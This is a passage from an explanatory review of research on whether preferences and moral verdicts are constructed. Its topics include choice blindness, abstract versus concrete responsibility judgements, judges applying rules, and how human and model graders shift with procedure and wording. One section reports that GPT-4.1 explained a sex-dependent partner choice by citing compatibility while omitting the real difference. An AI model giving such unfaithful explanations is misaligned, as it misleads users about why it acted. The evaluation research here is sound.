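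Those participants must have constructed their explanations, because there was no such judgement to explain. Whether they had also lacked a moral view is less clear. Most people trust a form they have just filled in, and anyone who follows the news can give reasons for and against surveillance. Hall and colleagues hesitate to call the original attitudes unreal, since that would imply that half of Swedes have no attitude on the most prominent moral issues of the day. People corrected the reversals more often when they had given strong ratings, which suggests that many did have a view to protect. (The trick also moved strong ratings further, which would make it easier to notice.)

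When participants in a face experiment later chose between the same pairs again, they picked the same face as before 93% of the time if their first choice had not been tampered with, but only 56% of the time if the experimenter had swapped the photographs after that choice. Part of the consistency in the ordinary trials therefore came from people believing they had preferred that face the first time, as Feldman and Lynch would expect.

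Political views can change in the same way. Shortly before the 2010 Swedish election, researchers secretly altered people's answers to a 12-item political questionnaire so that the total favoured the side they did not intend to vote for. Participants noticed only 20% of the altered answers. Afterwards, 10% switched their voting intention from one coalition to the other, and another 22% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reported shifts in opinion that were still present a week later and were larger among people who had to argue for the false answer.

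### The case for preferences that were there all along

Some of the older evidence that choosing changes preferences has not held up well. In a typical experiment, people rated several options, chose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rated everything again. The chosen option's rating usually rose relative to the rejected one's. But suppose someone slightly prefers Greece to Thailand and gives both a 6. They will probably choose Greece and rate it higher next time, even if their preference never changed. As Johansson and colleagues explain, some researchers made this problem worse by excluding people whose choices contradicted their first ratings.

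Tali Sharot and colleagues avoided this problem in 2010. They asked people to choose between two holiday destinations whose names would supposedly flash up too quickly to read, but the screen showed only nonsense words. The researchers then told people which destination they had "chosen", and people rated it higher than before. Ratings did not change in this way when a computer made the choice. Since the choice could not have revealed a preference, people's belief that they had made it must have created or strengthened one.

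Plott, whose experiments had failed to get rid of preference reversals, later defended what he called the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find out what they are, so their first answers to an unfamiliar question are unreliable. Some experiments support this view. In them, preference reversals became much rarer when people traded repeatedly, or when an experimenter exploited their inconsistent prices to take their money.

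But people can learn to be consistent without discovering anything. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students to consider the last digits of their social security number as a price for various goods. Students with higher digits then offered more, but the students still ordered their prices for different goods sensibly. Nobody's taste in wine depends on their social security number, so these consistent prices must have been based on an arbitrary starting point. Other researchers have since found that arbitrary numbers affect prices much less, so it is uncertain how often this happens outside the original experiments.

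Itamar Simonson raises a different objection, that people have inherent preferences which become apparent only when they meet the right object, so someone can be disposed to love a device nobody has invented yet. He grants that wording and context affect answers, but says the preferences they produce "often leave no trace" in later decisions. The experiments with swapped faces and altered questionnaires are exceptions, and suggest that a constructed answer lasts when people believe it is their own. A passing change of wording may not have a lasting effect.

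The idea of inherent preferences also risks being untestable, because if anything a person comes to like counts as something they were disposed to like, no evidence could show that they had constructed the preference. In *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, Hill (2008) makes a similar criticism of economists' theory of rational choice, which becomes almost a tautology if people have a ranking only at the moment of choosing. Hill also argues that people can be rational without having a complete and fixed ranking of everything they might want.

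Fewer findings than researchers often suggest require that people form their judgement only when asked. People who take sides on an invented bill must be forming that opinion as they answer, and people who explain a choice they never made must be inventing the explanation. Sharot's holiday study and the swapped-face experiments also show that believing one has given an answer can change what one prefers, although many of these people probably had some preference to begin with. Preference reversals, the order effect in the Clinton and Gore poll and most of the inconsistency on moral dilemmas would also occur if people already had a view but reported it imprecisely, translated it badly into prices or adjusted it to match what they had just said.

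## Do concrete cases draw different verdicts from general questions?

Most of the experiments so far compared two ways of presenting the same case, but researchers can also compare people's verdict on a case with their answer to the general question it falls under. Nichols and Knobe (2007) did this with students at the University of Utah in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*. The students read about Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. If John chooses French fries for lunch there, his choice had to happen, given the past. In Universe B, human decisions are the one exception. Over 90% of the students thought Universe B was more like our own.

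One group then answered a general question, whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for what they did, and 86% of these students said no. Philosophers call this view incompatibilism because it holds that responsibility is incompatible with determinism. Another group read about Bill, an inhabitant of Universe A who wants to be with his secretary and sets up a device that burns down his house with his wife and three children inside. In this group, 72% said that Bill was fully morally responsible.

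If nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, then Bill can't be either. Only 14% of the first group thought responsibility was possible, so if the groups were alike, at least 58% of the students would have contradicted themselves if asked both questions separately.

The researchers wondered whether the long story had made people forget that Bill's world was determined. So they shortened it to one sentence, in which Bill stabs his family, and asked whether it was *possible* that he was fully responsible. Half of the students said yes. This comparison is fairer because both questions now ask what is possible, and the gap falls from 58 points to 36.

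Nichols and Knobe found a similar gap with a story about a genetic condition that makes people do terrible things. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2018) repeated 40 experimental philosophy studies and got the original result about 70% of the time. They successfully replicated *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Mechanism*, a 2007 paper by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran that also compared general questions with particular acts.

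### Why a crime changes the answer

Nichols and Knobe suspect that emotion explains the difference. They propose that people hold a theory on which determinism rules out responsibility, but anger at a vivid crime leads them to blame the criminal anyway. To test this, they compared two concrete cases, a man who stalks and rapes a stranger and a man who cheats on his taxes. Mandelbaum and Ripley (2012) report in *Explaining the Abstract/Concrete Paradoxes in Moral Psychology* that, in Universe A, 64% thought the rapist could be fully responsible and 23% thought the tax cheat could. In Universe B, most people thought both could be.

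The tax cheat's case is as concrete as the rapist's, but people's verdicts on him were close to their answers to the general question, so making a case concrete doesn't seem to be enough to change the verdict. However, only 44 people judged the two men in Universe A, so the true gap could be between about 14 and 68 points. Rape is also a far more serious wrong than tax fraud, and people may respond to its seriousness without being carried away by anger.

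Other evidence on the role of emotion is mixed. In an experiment by Jennifer Lerner and colleagues, people who had watched a film of a bully beating a teenager held others more responsible in unrelated cases of negligence. But Mandelbaum and Ripley cite a 2012 experiment with patients whose dementia had severely blunted their emotions. If anger produced the verdict on Bill, these patients' verdicts on him should have been closer to their answers to the general question. They gave the same pattern of answers as healthy people.

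Mandelbaum and Ripley propose instead that people believe someone must be responsible whenever a norm is broken. Bill's crime triggers this belief, while the general question mentions no wrongdoing. Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran's results fit this quite well. They described a determined world called Erta, where a man named Smit either kills his wife or gives a large sum to an orphanage. People held Smit more responsible for the murder than they held Ertans responsible in general, but the donation made no clear difference. The tax cheat is harder to explain, since he breaks a norm too and most people didn't hold him responsible. Mandelbaum and Ripley allow emotion some role, so they could say that a minor offence has a weaker effect.

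People may also be answering different questions. In another experiment, people read about Dennis, whose neurological condition caused him either "to behave in certain ways" or to rape women, and they held him more responsible in the second version. Readers of the first version have to imagine what Dennis did, and they may picture something harmless. Students who answered the general question about Universe A may also have pictured something harmless, because they had just read about a man ordering French fries.

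People may also misunderstand what determinism involves. Later experiments suggest that people think someone in a determined universe could crave ice cream and buy some, but couldn't crave it and resist. The description of that universe doesn't imply this, since earlier events could cause someone to resist as easily as to give in. If people believe that determinism removes self-control, their answer to the general question is partly about a world without self-control. A story in which Bill carefully plans a fire might then correct the misunderstanding, which would make the concrete verdict better informed.

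### Judges and the rules they apply

Lawyers have long training in applying general rules to particular people, so one might expect them to be more consistent. Struchiner, de Almeida and Hannikainen (2020) tested this in *Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox*. One of their cases concerns a Brazilian law that requires university students to have finished secondary school. Almeida and Struchiner (2025), in *Paradoxo do abstrato e do concreto*, give the three versions:

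- The abstract version asks whether judges should make universities admit people who don't meet the requirement.
- The intermediate version describes a student who has passed the national entrance exam with two years of school still unfinished, and wants a court to let her enrol.
- The concrete version calls her Maria, names her school and university, and adds that she wants to avoid the strain of taking a very competitive exam again.

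The first experiment had 197 participants, most of them with some legal training. Each judged four cases at one of three levels of abstraction. Three of the cases involved clear rules and one the principle of human dignity. Verdicts at the concrete level differed from those at the other two levels, which did not differ reliably from each other. A second experiment, with 44 federal judges who averaged 20 years of legal experience, again found a difference between the abstract and concrete versions.

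Brazilian judges have a reputation for putting fairness ahead of the letter of the law, so the researchers and Polish colleagues repeated the experiment in Poland, where judges have the opposite reputation. The estimated share of people who wanted the court to intervene rose from 36% for the abstract versions to 44% for the intermediate and 48% for the concrete ones. The effect was much smaller than the one Nichols and Knobe found. The researchers found no sign that legal expertise reduced it, although among the 72 Polish judges alone the difference between the abstract and concrete versions was too small to rule out chance.

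The evidence that empathy causes the effect is also mixed. In Brazil, empathic people treated the intermediate cases like concrete ones, and less empathic people treated them like abstract ones. In Poland, empathic people were somewhat more willing to step in at every level of abstraction, which doesn't explain why the level mattered.

Not all of these differences are inconsistencies. The abstract question about university admission doesn't include the detail that the applicants passed the exam, so a judge could reject a rule admitting everyone without a certificate and still admit a student who has shown she is ready. General rules often allow such exceptions, but the claim that nobody in Universe A can be responsible allows none. Almeida and Struchiner acknowledge that someone could regard Maria as an exception. In *Verdadeiras exceções*, a comment on their chapter, Matricardi objects that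 the research fails to distinguish at least three phenomena that fit its definition of the paradox.

The objection is weaker when applied to the intermediate and concrete versions in the first Brazilian experiment. Both describe a student who has passed the exam, and a student's name and school have no bearing on her legal rights. But only the concrete version includes Maria's wish to avoid another exam, which is a reason to let her in, though not a very strong one.

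Showing judges both the abstract and the concrete version of a question is a good way to find out whether they see a relevant difference. Almeida and Struchiner report that Brazilian judges and law students who saw both tended to give every version the same answer, usually the one they favoured in the abstract. This suggests they did not think the details justified a different verdict. But the 2020 paper's more cautious summary reports "no single pattern" across experts and laypeople or across the exploratory and confirmatory experiments. People who see the versions together may also match their answers just to look consistent, as some survey respondents seem to do.

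### Whether cases change principles

People's general principles can also depend on which cases they have just considered, so the general verdict is not a fixed standard for comparison with the particular one. The 16-point effect of case order on philosophers' principles, mentioned earlier, comes from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012). More philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when cases like Switch came first. The doctrine holds that killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect.

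Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not reproduce this effect in their later experiment with Switch, Push and Drop, where 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when it came second. The confidence interval runs from 12 points in the opposite direction to 6 points in the original direction, which excludes an effect as large as the earlier 16 points. However, the later experiment also included the instructions to reflect, the Drop case and the disease problems, any of which might have changed the result. Only 66 philosophers answered under conditions close to those of 2012 and did not know about the earlier research. Among them, 22 of 40 (55%) endorsed the doctrine after one order and 14 of 26 (54%) after the other, but this sample is too small to rule out the original effect.

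In the later experiment, *which* cases people had seen did affect their answers. The researchers asked whether it is better, worse or the same to harm one person face to face, rather than less personally, in order to help several others. Of the philosophers who had seen Drop, where a lever opens a trapdoor, 32% said that harming someone in person was better, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push, where the agent shoves the victim. This shift could be justified if Push taught people something about face-to-face harm, but most of these philosophers already knew the trolley problem.

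Non-philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect more often after Push (60%) than after Drop (50%). This result is harder to defend, because both cases involve killing someone as a means and so give the doctrine equal support. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had predicted it. People judge Push much more harshly than Switch, partly because of the physical contact, and the doctrine is a convenient justification for the difference. The trend among philosophers was similar but weaker (63% and 57%) and could easily be due to chance.

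These effects are modest, and the researchers tested several principles and comparisons, so some of the results may be due to chance. If the effects are real, a philosopher who uses a verdict on a case to support a principle, and then uses the principle to confirm the verdict, has less independent support than it appears.

### Hypothetical choices and real ones

People who read a story don't have to live with the outcome, however concrete the story is. In 2018 the psychologists Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets set up a real version of the trolley problem with mice. Each participant stood in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The five would get a painful but harmless shock after 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. (No mouse actually got a shock.) Of the participants facing the cages, 84% pressed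 the button, while 66% of those who only read about the choice said they would. The share who refused was therefore about twice as high in the hypothetical version.

Participants in the real version had also answered traditional dilemmas about human victims, and their answers did not predict whether they would press the button. The researchers concluded that people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas are of little use in predicting how they will act.

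Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene replied that this overlooked earlier evidence that such dilemmas do predict behaviour, and that psychologists use them mainly to study how people think. There was also little variation to predict, because 84% of people did the same thing, and a person who would not kill a stranger to save five others might not mind giving one mouse a shock. The difference between 84% and 66% is more informative because both groups faced the same choice, but it doesn't show that the hypothetical verdicts were wrong. People who believe they shouldn't press the button may still press it when five animals are about to suffer in front of them.

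### Stated principles and particular choices in language models

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices imply. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied this distinction to language models. They wrote 23 general questions about subjects such as morality, risk and fairness, and paired each with several concrete scenarios in which the model had to choose between two options. They asked each general question in ten wordings to estimate how often a model endorsed a principle, and calculated how often its choices in the scenarios followed that principle. The difference between the two proportions is the model's deviation.

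The average deviation was 0.37 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Gemini deviated more on moral dilemmas (0.42 against 0.24), and GPT-4.1 deviated more on questions about returning favours (0.62 against 0.29). The researchers left Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, though it chose sides in the concrete scenarios.

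These numbers are a poor measure of inconsistency because many of the scenarios changed the facts. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two people. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a deviation, even though accepting one death to save five doesn't commit anyone to accepting two. A model that always answered this way would, by their count, follow its stated principle in one of the two scenarios and have a deviation of 0.5.

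Another of their examples is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the general question. GPT-4.1 had to choose a partner while playing either Peter or Kate, who had the same income and were equally attractive. As Peter it picked the better-looking candidate, and as Kate it picked the one who earned more. When the researchers asked about Kate's choice, the model gave compatibility as the reason and did not mention her sex, the only thing that had changed.

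These models were choosing for themselves or for a character, and a model judge that grades other models' answers may behave differently. Still, if a developer asks a judge whether it would reward an answer merely for being long, a "no" shouldn't be taken as evidence of how it will grade. The developer can test this by having it grade long and short answers of equal quality.

### Which verdict deserves more weight

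Nichols and Knobe think the answer depends on what produces each verdict. If anger stops people from applying their own theory of responsibility, their verdict on Bill is a mistake by their own standards and gives us little reason to think that determinism is compatible with responsibility. The tax cheat case supports this reading. It also describes a particular person and act, but it arouses little anger, and most people's verdicts were consistent with their general answer.

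One reason to trust the concrete verdict is that people may not know their own principles well. Linguists learn more about grammar from speakers' reactions to sentences than from speakers' theories of syntax, and people may likewise be better at recognising responsibility than at defining it. In his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that we should understand responsibility through attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, rather than through a theory of how the universe works. If he was right, someone who feels nothing about Bill's crime is not in a better position to judge it. Nichols and Knobe mention studies in which people with emotional deficits gave strange answers to moral questions, which suggests that people normally rely partly on emotion to make these judgements. But a judgement can be made in the normal way and still be wrong, as many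 judgements about probability are.

General answers also have a logical weakness. The claim that nobody in Universe A can be responsible covers every possible act there, so one exception would refute it. Few people can survey all the possibilities before they answer, so a convincing case should sometimes overturn a principle. Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that people rely on a rule of thumb against blaming someone for an act that something else determined. The rule works well when a person spills coffee because someone bumped into them, but it may not extend to a planned murder in a world where everything has a cause.

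When Nichols and Knobe explained the conflict to 19 people and asked them to resolve it, 10 kept the general verdict and 9 kept the verdict on Bill. The sample is far too small to show which verdict most people would keep, but it suggests that people can see the contradiction and still disagree about how to resolve it.

Courts have a further reason to want consistency. Brazil's Supreme Court can review a law in the abstract or in an appeal that sets out one person's history, so whether a law survives could depend on which procedure someone used to challenge it. Almeida and Struchiner nevertheless describe an argument for leaving the inconsistency alone. If we can't know which kind of verdict is right, using both ensures that the court decides at least some cases correctly. But it doesn't raise the expected number of correct decisions. If each method is equally likely to be right, the court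 will decide 50 of 100 cases correctly on average, whether it uses one method throughout or splits the cases equally. Splitting them would also give people in the same position different decisions.

It makes more sense to ask what the concrete version added. If it added a relevant fact, such as that the student had passed the exam, the concrete verdict takes more into account and should usually be preferred. If it added only a name, the two verdicts should agree, and a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Bill's case is harder because the story adds a terrible crime, and philosophers disagree about whether the seriousness of a crime can make someone responsible for it. The tax cheat case gives some reason to favour the general verdict here, since it is hard to see why determinism would excuse tax fraud but not murder.

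## Do people who grade model outputs change their verdicts with the procedure?

Developers usually test a model judge by measuring how often it agrees with human labels, and they count each disagreement as the judge's mistake. But the people who supplied the labels were also answering a specific question in a specific format. If a different format would have changed their labels, whether the judge passes could depend on which format was used. Experiments on moral dilemmas don't show how much the format affects graders' labels, because grading chatbot answers against a list of criteria is a different kind of task.

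### Scores and rankings of the same answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked crowd workers to judge answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. Thirteen workers scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the same answers in pairs and either chose the better one or called them equal. Both groups had instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The researchers pooled three workers' judgements of each item, then checked whether the higher-scoring answer in each of 500 pairs had also won the comparison.

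| | Ranked equal | First ranked better | Second ranked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two procedures agreed on 40.6% of pairs and gave opposite winners in 14.2%, or about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner. In the other 45%, the answers tied under one procedure but not the other, which is not necessarily a contradiction when the scale has only seven points. Bansal and colleagues describe both groups, about 60% of pairs, as an inconsistency problem, which overstates the conflict.

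Different people scored and ranked the answers, so some of the disagreement must come from the people rather than the procedure. The closest thing to a baseline is how often one worker's ranking matched the majority of three others, which was 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called the pair equal. Counted the same way, the scores and rankings in the table match 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45.0%), about as often as rankings by different workers did. Two panels of three rankers would probably have agreed with each other more often than a panel agrees with one person, so the procedure may have had some effect, but these data don't show how much.

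In another of their tests, annotators scored both answers in a pair side by side, still on a scale from 1 to 7. The resulting order differed from the order based on separate scores in 58% of 500 comparisons. This result is just as hard to interpret, because either seeing the answers together changes the scores about as much as switching to rankings does, or most of the disagreement in both tests is noise.

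The workers' explanations are better evidence that the procedure affected their verdicts. For one pair of answers, workers who ranked them preferred the dense answer and found the other dull, while workers who scored them marked the dense answer down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

The procedure may also affect which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on rankings. For each of 553 new instructions, both models selected the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and crowd workers compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model. When workers ranked pairs, the answers selected by the ranking-trained model won 45.1% of the time and those selected by the score-trained model 39.2%. When workers scored answers separately, the score-trained model was 0.7 points ahead. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a margin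 of error of up to about four points, so the evidence for this reversal is tentative.

### Splitting one question across two screens

A larger experiment varied only the layout of the form and gave everyone the same definitions. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 Americans to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and collected three labels per tweet with each layout.

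| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

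People applied each label least often when both appeared on the same screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is also the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. Perhaps people who had ticked one box felt they had finished with the tweet, whereas a separate screen made them consider the other label too. People who went through the whole set twice, once for each label, applied a label less often when it came in the second round, possibly because they were tired by then.

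The order of the two screens for a single tweet mattered much less. The researchers report a clear difference in hate speech labels between the two orders, but the gap is 1.4 points, only about two standard errors even if every label had come from a different person. The gap was much larger in an earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, where people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Splitting the questions also lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive in Beck's experiment, from 40.0% to about 35%, but raised it by seven points in the later one. Both experiments suggest that labels depend on the layout, but a developer could not have used the earlier result to correct the later labels.

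It is harder to tell how many individual tweets changed label because of the layout. Kern and colleagues found each tweet's most common label under each layout, then measured how well these labels agreed across layouts, correcting for chance as kappa does. Agreement was between 0.63 and 0.74 for offensive language and between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. They did not repeat any layout with new people, so an unknown amount of the disagreement would have occurred even if the layout had stayed the same.

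The items were tweets rather than model outputs, but the same problem could arise when a developer checks a model judge. Suppose the human labels came from a single screen, and the developer asks the judge about offensiveness in a separate prompt. A judge that matches people who were asked separately would flag about seven percentage points more tweets than the human labels do, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it was oversensitive.

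### Labelling the same text months apart

Neither experiment measured how often graders repeat their own verdicts. Shvets (2026) notes in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* that researchers measure this far less often than agreement between people. Shvets cites Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) on how measuring it helps separate inconsistency from real differences in how people would label an item.

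Shvets had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels, such as "preparation", "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert placed the boundaries fairly consistently, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73 depending on the myth, but chose the labels less consistently, with a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29.

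The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the changes. Many of the changes were small. In one myth, there were 30 cases where the expert started a label one step earlier or later than in another session, compared with 12 expected by chance. Three language models repeated their labels much more consistently (0.50 to 0.85), but the comparison is unfair because their sessions were almost back to back, while the expert waited months.

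If people who grade long model outputs behave the same way, they will reliably find the passage where an answer goes wrong but name the fault differently each time. The evidence comes from one reader of three myths, so it only suggests this possibility. Shvets also proposes using the gap between the stability of boundaries and the stability of labels to detect model-produced annotations presented as human. This seems premature, because on one myth the gap for Google's Gemini was as large as the expert's.

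### Criteria that change during grading

Graders can also change their labels because their standard has changed. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for model outputs. The tool suggests criteria, has the developer mark some outputs good or bad, and selects the checks that best match those marks. Nine people who built products with language models used it for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. Most worked with 100 outputs in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had tried to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe them.

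The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they developed those criteria partly through grading, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, at first rejected any output in which the model had picked out something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that *most* of the items be proper nouns.

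Others discovered that one of their rules had never been precise. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another would let it list Nike without the symbol. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

In an experiment on a simpler task, a stated rule was again a poor guide to the verdict on a case, as it was for the judges who considered abstract and concrete versions of a law. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asked people to describe which email addresses a website should accept. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, and later accepted one ending in .edu. They probably hadn't thought of university addresses when writing the rule, rather than having changed their mind about them.

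The participants may have relaxed the proper-noun rule because the model often failed to meet it. In that case, a better model would have left them with a stricter rule, whereas people discovering what they had wanted all along should reach much the same rule whichever model they grade. Researchers could test this by having two groups grade outputs from different models and then giving both groups the same final set. Shankar and colleagues did not do this or count how many marks changed. Asking people to think aloud and refine their criteria may also have encouraged some of the drift. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria would keep changing even with more time, because they depend on the outputs people see, but 40-minute sessions are too short to settle that.

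Drift of this kind makes a model judge look worse than it is. Suppose someone grades 100 outputs and relaxes the proper-noun rule after the first 40. If 20 outputs, spread evenly, are mostly but not entirely proper nouns, the person will reject eight of them before the change and accept the other twelve after it. A judge that applies the final rule perfectly will then match only 92% of the person's labels. The obvious remedy is to regrade the early outputs, and several participants did change earlier marks. One participant instead twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. That would make the labels look more stable without making them a better record of what the person wanted.

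### When more than one label is defensible

Graders can also have a settled view that the form gives them no way to express. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term *rating indeterminacy* for items where a rater would consider more than one label reasonable. For instance, a comment might be toxic if meant seriously and harmless if meant as a joke, and the instructions may not specify which reading to use. Most forms still require one label (forced choice). The alternative is to ask for what the researchers call a response set, which contains every label that could reasonably apply.

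Suppose 20% of raters think a comment can only be toxic, 50% think it can only be harmless and 30% think either label is reasonable. If those 30% choose at random when they have to pick one label, 35% of all raters will say "toxic". If they always choose "harmless", only 20% will. In both cases, half of the raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label. The 35% could also come from a group in which 35% think the comment can only be toxic and 65% think it can only be harmless. Guerdan and colleagues prove that raters' response sets, the labels each rater considers reasonable, cannot be recovered from forced choices unless the form has an option for each combination of labels, such as a "maybe" that means both are reasonable.

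Whether raters can give only one label or more than one can change which model judge looks best. Suppose a developer has 100 comments, of which 40 are clearly toxic, 40 are clearly harmless and 20 are borderline. Judges X and Y both label the clear comments correctly. For the borderline comments, human raters accept both labels but choose "harmless" if they can give only one. Judge X also accepts both labels but chooses "toxic" if it can give only one. Judge Y accepts only "harmless" for these comments.

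| | Humans | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled toxic under forced choice | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| "Toxic" accepted as a reasonable label | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Agreement with humans, forced choice | | 80% | 100% |
| Agreement with humans on whether "toxic" is reasonable | | 100% | 80% |

Forced choice favours judge Y. But if the developer wants to filter out everything that people could reasonably call toxic, Y will miss all 20 borderline comments and X will catch them. If the filter should remove only comments that are toxic on every reasonable reading, the two judges do equally well.

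Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11 real rating tasks. In the final version of the paper, which covers nine commercial models, choosing a judge by its agreement with forced-choice labels led to performance up to 31% worse than choosing by response sets. In an earlier version, which covers eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh on a toxic-comment task under forced choice, but Mistral Small ranked first with response sets.

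The researchers had both forced choices and response sets from the models, but only forced choices from people. They therefore had to assume how often a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values based on the models' behaviour, using the same value for every item within a task. At a value of 30%, even a comment that every rater called harmless counts as one that 30% of them would have accepted as toxic, which is implausible for a friendly remark about the weather. The argument that forced choice can pick the wrong judge is sound, but the 31% depends on response sets that no human rater gave. Collecting some would not be expensive, since in their simulations having both kinds of answer for just 100 items allowed them to choose a judge almost as well as with complete data.

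People also differ in how often they decline to choose. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of assistant answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and could always answer "neutral". Annotators who often answered "neutral" on one task tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.73). Only ten people did both tasks, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

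If the tendency is real, forbidding ties will make some graders look much less reliable than others. One grader might call 40% of pairs neutral and another 5%. If each picks at random on those pairs when they have to choose, the first will contradict themselves on 20% of all pairs when asked again and the second on 2.5%, even though neither has changed their mind about any answer.

### Questions that left later verdicts unchanged

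Li and colleagues found no sign that extra questions disturb a grader's later verdicts, though the evidence so far might suggest that any extra question will. They recruited 388 people for tasks about three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses to accept. In some groups, GPT-4 spent five minutes eliciting people's preferences through open questions, yes-or-no questions or invented examples for them to judge. In another group, people wrote a short paragraph about them instead. Everyone then judged a new set of cases.

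For each case, the researchers compared the share of people who said yes after talking to the model with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph. The two shares were generally close, with no overall shift in either direction. Participants reported that the model's questions raised considerations they had not thought of, so thinking about new considerations does not necessarily change people's verdicts.

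The result is some evidence against the worry that a model might steer people towards preferences that are easier for it to predict. But each subject and method had only 20 to 30 people, so the share saying yes to a single case could have moved by 20 percentage points without being distinguishable from chance. Shifts in opposite directions would also have cancelled out. The comparison group had also just put its preferences into words, so if doing that changes later verdicts, it could have changed them in both groups.

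The finding is compatible with the experiments on swapped photographs and altered questionnaires, because GPT-4 only asked people what they thought and did not misreport their answers.

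## How far do a model judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions?

Experiments on human graders rarely repeat a judgement with nothing changed, but with a model judge a repeat takes only another call. Bellibatlu and colleagues used such repeats in JudgeSense, the benchmark behind the method, explained earlier, of subtracting test-retest disagreement. It contains 880 items from existing human-labelled collections. They gave these to 25 judges from eight developers, not including OpenAI: seven models from Alibaba, four from Meta, three each from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral, and one each from Moonshot and Zhipu.

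Each item came with two wordings of the instruction, and the judge answered each wording twice. One pair for checking facts reads:

- Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only.
- Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO.

| What the judge decided | Possible answers | Excess disagreement | Clearly above 2 points after grouping judges by developer |
|---|---|---|---|
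| How coherent a summary is | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points | Yes |
| Whether a statement is factually correct | YES or NO | 5.7 points | Yes |
| Which of two responses is better | A or B | 4.5 points | No |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | A or B | 3.4 points | No |

Excess disagreement is a squared gap between probabilities, so its true value is positive whenever two wordings produce even slightly different probabilities. Because an excess above zero therefore means little, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether each effect exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they thought would matter in practice. They set that threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

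Models from one developer share training data and methods, so seven Alibaba models that react to a wording in the same way are not seven independent pieces of evidence. If every judge counts separately, all four tasks pass the threshold. Grouping the judges by developer makes the standard errors about one and a half times as large, and then only coherence and factuality pass.

The excess also varied widely between judges. On coherence, it ranged from 6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33 for Llama 3.1 8B, excluding judges that contradicted themselves too often for it to be measured. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the researchers tested three Anthropic models and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge, but they have since withdrawn that conclusion.

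### What a yes-or-no answer can hide

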